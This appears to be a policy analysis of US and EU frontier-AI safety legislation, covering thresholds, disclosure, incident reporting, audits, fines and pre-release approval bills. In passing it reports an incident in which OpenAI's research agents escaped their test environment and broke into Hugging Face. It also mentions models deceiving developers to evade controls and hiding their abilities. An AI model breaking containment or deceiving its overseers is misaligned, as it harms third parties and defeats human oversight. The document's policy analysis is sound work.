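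These examples make the test look worse than it is. The bill requires auditors to take probability and magnitude "into consideration" but does not require them to multiply the two, and it lets the regulator set minimum requirements for their assessments. Those requirements could give extra weight to irreversible losses or mandate inexpensive safeguards. A zero-risk standard would not be better, because no general-purpose model could meet it. But the July text leaves the most important choice about acceptable danger to whoever writes the regulations.

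### Which developers and models

The FRONTIER Act applies only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts these companies by their revenue and by what they have spent on AI development over the past 36 months, including their affiliates' revenue and spending.

| Category in the July 22 text | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
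|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Frontier developers would have to publish a report on each model they release and notify the government of serious incidents. Large frontier developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. Only very large developers would face the test that weighs benefits against risks.

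The simpler June draft reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and exempted anyone with revenue of $50 million or less. The July version removed that exemption and added the spending test, which is probably a better guide to how advanced a laboratory's research is.

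A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher category. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest category and would not have to write a safety framework. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would avoid this gap. It would cover developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

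The FRONTIER Act would mostly cover models that a company never releases. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use as well as its release, so the Act would have covered the unreleased research model in OpenAI's July incident. A large developer would have to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. But it would not have to publish a report on a new model until it made that model available to outsiders.

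It is harder to tell whether the bill covers companies that build on existing models. The bill counts the computation of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The total is above the threshold, so the startup might count as a frontier developer, although it supplied less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. The text does not settle whether such a company has "trained" a frontier model.

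The bill's definition could miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one so that the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities. The bill does not mention the computation the large model used to produce that output, so a distilled model could stay below 10^26 operations.

The definitions do not exempt open-weight models. Making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment, and the bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment.

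### Why a computation threshold goes out of date

If better training methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t after t years. If g were three, for illustration, it would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, less than 4% of the threshold. Developers the law does not cover could then build a dangerous ability that only the largest laboratories could build when Congress passed the law.

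Anthropic's June proposal set the threshold at 10^25 operations. At the same rate of improvement, this tenfold reduction would keep the threshold useful for about two more years. It would also cover more models that pose no catastrophic danger.

A fixed number also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper, because more companies can afford 10^26 operations, including for models that are unremarkable by then. The FRONTIER Act deals only with this problem. Its regulator would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The regulator would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but the usual response to such advances would be a lower threshold, which only Congress could enact. The June draft was more flexible, with the director of CAISI recommending each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the key definitions.

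Under the FRONTIER Act, a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations would not be a frontier model, even if the company that trained it were large enough for every duty in the act. The model's risks would therefore not legally be catastrophic risks. The definition of a frontier model also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers, although using more can make the same model more capable.

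### Three cases

*An engineered outbreak infects 60 people.* The outbreak would meet the threshold only if more than 50 people died or were seriously injured, so it would fall short if 20 of the 60 had only a mild fever. A single release of a pathogen would probably count as one incident even if people fell ill over several weeks. Investigators would also have to show that the model contributed materially, with help that was not publicly available (under the FRONTIER Act) or was expert-level (under SB 53).

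The number of people actually harmed matters less for what the developer should have done beforehand, because the definition is about foreseeable risk. A model that can help cause an outbreak of 40 serious cases can probably help cause a much larger one, so its developer would have had to address that danger in its safety framework regardless of how many cases occurred.

If sixty people died separately after using the same chatbot, the number would be above the threshold, but neither SB 53 nor the July text would treat the deaths as a catastrophe because they were not a single incident. The earlier version of SB 53 might have counted them together as a "course of conduct", and the June draft had no single-incident rule. Even under those versions, the deaths would need a listed cause. A chatbot that encourages suicide is not helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control, and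 a prosecutor would struggle to show that its words would have been murder or assault if a person had written them. Legislators have left such deaths to the separate chatbot bills.

A near miss, in which a model almost causes a disaster but injures nobody, can be good evidence of a catastrophic risk because the legal term covers what could happen. Whether the developer must report it depends on the separate definition of a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the state laws required actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, but the June draft did not. The FRONTIER Act also covers stolen model weights and loss of control without requiring an injury. It adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk.

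The bill does not define "loss of control", which might cause trouble in cases like OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI could stop its agents once it realised what they were doing, so a developer in that position could argue that it had merely failed to notice and had never lost control. This ambiguity is a problem because the main reason to require reports of near misses is to get early warnings.

### The dispute over the 50-person figure

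The thresholds had been in California law for a year before they became a public controversy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent and exceeded those thresholds. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem. Truthdig ran a harsher headline, *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026).

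That headline misdescribes the draft, which would not have made any killing lawful. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and "does not absolve companies of liability". *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) adds that a threshold for using one power does not mean smaller harms are acceptable. Similarly, a speed limit of 70 does not make every crash at 60 acceptable. Neely does, however, question whether a regulated company should be the one to propose such a threshold.

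The critics could better argue that, even though the threshold measures predicted harm rather than actual deaths, officials might foresee a serious danger and still be unable to act because it was too small to meet the threshold. Civic Shout's campaign petition, *Tell Congress*, comes close to making this argument.

The defence that a threshold only triggers duties works well for SB 53, where the threshold determines which risks a company must plan for and disclose, and the state keeps its other powers. It works poorly for Anthropic's draft, where the threshold would limit the power to stop a model. Cimino maintained that the threshold did not affect the government's other tools, but Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim adds that the draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk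 grounds.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have used a similar number to protect companies. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the bill, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for harm to 100 or more people.

Cimino accepted that it was probably "time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz sees the old figures as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and companies, which wanted them higher. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face has since strengthened the worried side by giving it a real example.

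A lower casualty threshold would help most where officials must prove the likely casualties to a judge, or where the harm has a natural limit, as in an attack on one hospital. It would matter less for biological weapons, because no test can distinguish a model that could help kill 49 people from one that could help kill 51. Cutting the threshold from 50 to 10 would not bring the 60 chatbot deaths under these laws unless legislators also changed the single-incident rule and the list of causes, which have attracted far less attention than the threshold.

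## What would developers have to publish, report and have audited?

Suppose a Californian company earns $1 billion a year and is training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, it is a large frontier developer and must produce documents for the state and the public. The law doesn't specify how to build the model or forbid its release. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this "a very light-touch approach".

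The approach came from the academics Newsom consulted after he vetoed SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they called it "trust but verify". Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them choose their precautions and then tries to give outsiders some way to check them.

### One developer under SB 53

The company first has to publish a safety framework. This must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it tests for them, what precautions it then takes, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and who is responsible for this work. The law leaves the content of the framework to the company. For example, the company must state at what point a model's skill in biology would call for extra safeguards, but it chooses that point itself. It must review the framework every year and publish any material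 change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

The company then tests the model against its own thresholds. If it starts using the model internally, the public learns nothing yet, but the company must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's disaster agency, the California Office of Emergency Services, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule.

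The company must publish a report on the model by the day of release. The report includes basic information, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. ZwillGen notes that a model card, the technical summary most developers already publish with a new model, can meet this requirement. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

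Developers have to report their results honestly, but bad results do not by themselves block a release. A company could report that its model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon and release it the same day, as long as its framework allowed that.

Under SB 53, a company must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state definitions of these incidents mostly require actual harm. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack as a loss of control. The law's clause on models that deceive their developer does not require injury, but OpenAI's agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

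Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, missing a deadline or misleading the public.

SB 53 requires no audit, so the attorney general has to find out some other way that a company has broken its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company had skipped a safety test would have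 to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but was not written for this kind of danger.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, applies from January 1, 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish a yearly report. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience examining reluctant companies than a disaster agency has.

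Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit, which Zweifel-Keegan identifies as its main difference from the other state laws. The audit could matter more than a shorter deadline because an auditor inside the company can compare its framework with test records and emails, which a journalist or an attorney general usually sees only after a leak or a lawsuit. But if auditors check only whether the company kept its promises, a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

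### The federal drafts of June and July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American AI Act would have made most of these duties national. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the same deadlines for reporting incidents as California's, 15 days and 24 hours, but sets fines of up to $1 million a day. Auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked whether a large developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The draft also protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. A worker dismissed for doing so could have got the job back and received double the lost pay, plus interest.

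Three weeks later Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that covered only incident reporting. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), developers would have seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats. Moran thought a separate bill would be more likely to pass.

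The July text of the FRONTIER Act cuts the deadline to 72 hours. That period begins when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In July, OpenAI would have met the deadline in every one of these texts, because it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a day after connecting it to its own models. The damaging delay came earlier, when staff let the evaluation continue despite the monitoring alert of June 27. That alert alone probably wouldn't have triggered the deadline. A reporting deadline does little to make a company notice an incident, though it can stop the company from hiding one it knows about.

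Like SB 53, the July text also requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks of their internal use of models every three months. The government might therefore have heard about OpenAI's research model before the attack, but only through OpenAI's own assessment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on keeping models contained. The July text's list of subjects for a safety framework includes protecting model weights from theft, but not keeping a model inside its test environment.

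### The new Under Secretary and the 180-day rules

The FRONTIER Act would transfer the central role from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write the rules for licensing auditors, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require a new disclosure.

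The minimum requirements are the bill's biggest departure from SB 53. California's law requires a company to have a threshold for dangerous abilities, while the federal under secretary could reject a particular threshold as too vague. But the bill specifies only which subjects the rules must address, not how demanding they should be, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* calls the rulemaking power "narrow". An under secretary who disliked regulation could issue requirements that every existing framework already met.

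Six months is also a short time for a US agency to propose rules, collect public comments and answer them. Even if the office met its deadline, the main safeguard would take effect slowly, because a very large developer would not have to hire a licensed auditor until a year after the first suitable one received its licence. If licensing took six months after the rules appeared, the developer would have about two years from enactment to hire its auditor, and the first report could come six months after that. If developers kept releasing models at the pace of 2026, the models in that report would be several generations newer than those Congress had in mind when it voted.

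The July bill gives the new office few resources. It authorises no money for the under secretary, apart from fees that cover the cost of a public register of developers, whereas the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The July bill also does not give the office a general power to demand documents or question staff after an incident.

The July text also drops the June draft's whistleblower protection. This is odd because the bill requires the under secretary to set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. Employees could use the channel, but nothing in the bill would stop their employer from firing them for doing so.

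### What Trahan's revision changed

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the revision would keep stronger state laws in force and let the government block dangerous models. The July text already allowed emergency orders, but it would have overridden the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports.

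This would require the imaginary company to follow a state's rule as well as the federal one wherever the state's was stricter. If a federal official wrote weak requirements for frameworks, or never hired enough people to read the frameworks, New York's office and Illinois's auditors would still be doing their work. Under the July text, the states would have had to stop imposing such duties, whether or not the federal replacement worked. The disadvantage of keeping both sets of rules is duplication, because a company could have to explain the same incident to several agencies with different definitions and deadlines.

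### How the European Union's rules compare

The European Union had binding rules before any US state did. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. Since August 2, 2025, companies that put such models on the EU market have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

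Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and has to show another way that it complies with the law. Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model before release and, in most cases, brings in independent evaluators. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

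Under this system, model reports go to the AI Office, so the public sees less than in California. The regulator sees more than its California counterpart, and it can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. The European Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

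CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The approaches still differ considerably in who does the checking:

| Measure | Normal deadline for reporting an incident | Required outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), as enacted September 2025 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended in 2026 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
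| Great American AI Act, draft of June 4, 2026 | 15 days | Licensed auditor, twice a year | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 22, 2026 | 72 hours | Yearly audit, plus a licensed auditor for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days | Independent evaluators in most cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

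### What the first year of SB 53 showed

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), argues that SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law lets them learn before they decide on stricter rules. The guide considers SB 53 a "critical first step" by that standard and notes that it has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois.

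But they also list work that California still has to do: strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, prepare for recursive self-improvement, and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The last was one of the law's original purposes. It is troubling that this work remained unfinished after a year in which, according to the guide, models found unknown software flaws and got into other organisations' databases.

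The largest developers have published frameworks and release reports with their new models, so they are meeting the duties that anyone can check online. It is much harder to tell whether they follow the frameworks.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against the company's wishes. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An outsider could not settle the dispute without OpenAI's internal test results, and would still have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote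 and could change.

The state has not yet published a summary of incidents. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish one each year, with the information anonymised and combined. Readers might learn that developers reported four incidents, but not which developers. If the summary shows none, readers won't know whether there were no incidents, developers didn't report them, or the definition was too narrow to cover them.

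### How much the fines would hurt

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, it is 0.002%, or about ten minutes of revenue.

| Penalty | Share of revenue at $500 million a year | Share of revenue at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | 0.6% | 0.006% |
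| FRONTIER Act (July), one violation lasting 30 days | 6% | 0.06% |
| EU AI Act, maximum | Slightly over 3% | 3% |

Suppose a new model would raise the larger company's revenue by 1%. Each week of delay would then cost it about $9.6 million in sales. If the tests in its framework need one more week, the company would earn more by skipping them and paying SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, even if it were certain to be caught. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would total $7 million for that week, which might well make skipping the tests unprofitable, since sales are not all profit. The European maximum of $1.5 billion would certainly make it unprofitable, if the Commission ever imposed it.

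A flat fine is therefore harshest on the companies with the least money, which usually don't have the most dangerous models. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would fix that. But the fine is only part of the penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could ask a court to order compliance, and a company that ignored the order would face much worse than a fine. Any lawsuit would also make internal documents public, and a company that sells to banks and hospitals has good reason to avoid a public finding that it lied about safety.

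### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that dictated particular tests would soon require the wrong ones, but a duty to disclose would still make sense. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that a government can enforce. Companies could previously drop their published safety policies without legal consequence. Now a company that ignores its framework is breaking the law, which gives its safety staff a stronger argument when colleagues want to release a model early.

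Some evidence from other industries suggests that publicity can change behaviour. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the reported total for the original chemicals fell by almost half in the first decade or so. Some of that fall was probably real, and some came from changes in how factories estimated their own releases. Releases were reported in pounds, so a newspaper could rank the worst factories in a town. AI developers' safety frameworks are harder to compare because they have no common unit. One company's "high" risk may be another's "medium", and few customers will read the frameworks.

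Disclosure also helps people other than customers. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued in an announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an AI system escaping its test environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". With disclosure, other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness, and potential victims could prepare. An early report from OpenAI might have helped Hugging Face in July if OpenAI had known its models were responsible.

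The most serious objection is that companies still write their own rules. SB 53 may encourage them to write weaker ones. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework but not for having a modest one, so its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will not release the model until" with "we will consider". The 30-day rule would also let a company relax a safeguard, release the model the next day, and explain the change four weeks later. Anyone who noticed could complain, but the model would already be in use.

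Supporters can reply that if a company weakens its published framework, the change is at least visible, and that critics and rival companies will point it out. That depends on people paying attention and caring, and industry has more staff for this work than its critics do. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies had already weakened SB 53 itself. Newsom, who signed it, said that it "does a little, not enough", and Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes this remark against those who want to make it the national standard. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would address the problem more directly if the under secretary made them specific.

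### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The FRONTIER Act would use auditors for most of the verification that SB 53 lacks. All large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very large ones, probably about five companies at present, would also hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their framework and safeguards were adequate.

This second auditor would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to reply with its planned corrections, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge whether they were enough. Within 30 days, the public would get a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new information undermined an earlier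 favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to report it.

These rights are strong compared with the voluntary arrangements METR accepted for its risk report. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

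The most obvious problem is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The licensed audits would have only about five customers, so an auditor that lost one would lose about a fifth of its possible market.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, measured this effect. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories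 reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. A second auditor could also measure the factories' smoke again, whereas two honest experts could easily disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, which would make a biased judgement harder to catch.

The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this remedy. Developers could not make payment for the yearly audit depend on its result, and neither developer nor auditor could hold a financial interest in the other. The under secretary could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, which resembles the repeated measurements in Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent. But developers would still choose their auditors. Congress could copy the Gujarat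 system more fully by charging developers a fee and having the under secretary assign the auditors.

That would still leave a shortage of independent experts. The field is small: since working on the Carnegie guide, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't suggest that their work was biased, but a rule that excluded everyone with recent ties to the industry might leave too few people who know how to test a frontier model.

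The July text would also protect auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, probably no firm could get enough insurance to take the work. But this leaves the loss of the auditor's licence as the main penalty for a careless audit. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models that the auditor verified turn out to have lacked acceptable safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction.

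An auditor that found a serious problem might not be able to get it fixed. The under secretary's rules could require some corrections, but the bill itself sets no fine for a developer that rejects its auditor's recommendations. If the auditor considered the danger imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Otherwise, the developer could publish the criticism with redactions and keep selling the model.

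## Should a powerful model need government approval before release?

A pre-release approval law would bar a developer from selling a model until a public authority agreed. Part of the industry once wanted such a law. OpenAI openly advocated licensing frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that May that he favoured creating an agency to grant and revoke licences.

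The federal government may already be holding up some releases without such a law. Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary reviews (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But two months later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, an approval law would set written rules for a veto the government already uses.

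### Three ways to control a release

The oldest of the three main bills, S. 2938, would make testing compulsory. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to open a testing programme for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data, model weights and architecture details. The department's testers would attack the model's safeguards with techniques at least as strong as those they expected from real attackers. Some tests would be classified, and outside assessors would take part where feasible.

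The testers would look for signs of loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to infrastructure and "scheming behavior", such as hiding abilities from the developer. They would also consider damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs. The developer would then receive a formal report. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy such a model, even as a free open-weight download, without complying with the programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

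U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, sets no score that a model must reach. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model gives terrorists substantial help, and release the model the next day. The energy secretary would in effect decide only whether the developer had cooperated, leaving the developer to decide whether the model was safe enough. The bill lacks a required score because it is closer to a compulsory experiment than to a licensing law, and its stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to regulate AI later. Within 360 days the secretary would recommend standards and possibly licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

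The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before internal use and again before release. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, adds that violations would bring civil penalties and promises developers "due process".

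Evaluators inside a company can watch training, question staff and read results before anyone edits them. The model's weights can also stay at the company, whereas S. 2938 could put copies in a government building that would need the same protection against theft. But evaluators who find problems may not get them fixed in time. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, and the Fed concluded in its own review that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

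Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, is the only full licensing bill of the three. Developers would need approval to release an advanced model, under a system run by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The government would rely on private experts at independent verification organizations to test the models. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company and warned that regulation should not lock in monopolies.

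The three bills differ most when officials are slow or undecided:

| | S. 2938, September 2025 | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft, December 2026 | MONITOR Act, December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department, with some outside assessors | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | Developer takes part in testing | Model meets government standards | Government approves the model |
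| Who could stop a release | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Commerce secretary | Commerce Department regulator |
| If officials reach no decision | Developer may release | Developer may release if the model meets the standards | Developer may not release |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, January 3, 2027, the standards would not apply until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is unavoidable because nobody has yet written the standards or hired the evaluators.

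### Deadlines and appeals

A licensing law can fail because of its timetable. Hashim and colleagues mention no review period or special appeal route in either the SAFE AI draft or the MONITOR Act, and S. 2938 sets no deadline for testing a particular model. Where a statute sets no deadline, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time, and a company can sue over unreasonable delay.

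A company can also challenge a refusal in court. The judge would normally review whether the officials had considered the evidence and explained their decision rationally, rather than decide again whether the model was safe. Such a case could easily take a year. By then the company would probably have a newer model, so winning would do little good unless the law provided for a faster review.

A fixed deadline helps the developer, but the law must then specify what happens if the regulator misses it. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal legislation would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that CAISI could not block the model and that the developer could release it if CAISI had not finished in time. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

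American drug law once worked in a similar way. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a reviewer named Frances Kelsey received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects in thousands of children. A busier or less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

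Another Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model before release. The board could run most computer-based tests in that time, but not a trial like the one that put novices in a biology laboratory. It would therefore have to rely on computer-based tests, which can be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

### The duty of care and Cantwell's framework

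In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar discussed a less direct approach, a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

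A duty of care covers how a company behaves, so a careful developer could meet it and still produce a dangerous model. The negotiators therefore also discussed letting the government block certain releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a process in which the government would decide first and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The model would presumably stay off the market during the lawsuit. If the government instead had to persuade a judge first, the company could release the model while officials were still preparing their case.

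The senators disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The negotiators never published a text, and the talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on October 7, though it is a set of principles and not yet a bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would write measurable standards, and no covered model could go on the market until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists "autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments" among the dangers to address. The framework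 also calls for continuous testing and special standards for open-source models.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Americans cannot buy a new prescription drug or board a new type of airliner until a federal agency has approved it. Requiring approval for AI would therefore have precedent, but the agencies that review drugs and airliners can use tests that doctors or engineers already accept, and they know a good deal about how often those products fail.

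A drug company normally has to run controlled trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company states in advance which result will count as success. FDA reviewers then examine the data. Their target is usually ten months for a standard application and six for an urgent one, plus two months of initial checks for a completely new drug. They can estimate the rate of a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred, because a trial with 3,000 patients should produce about 30 cases.

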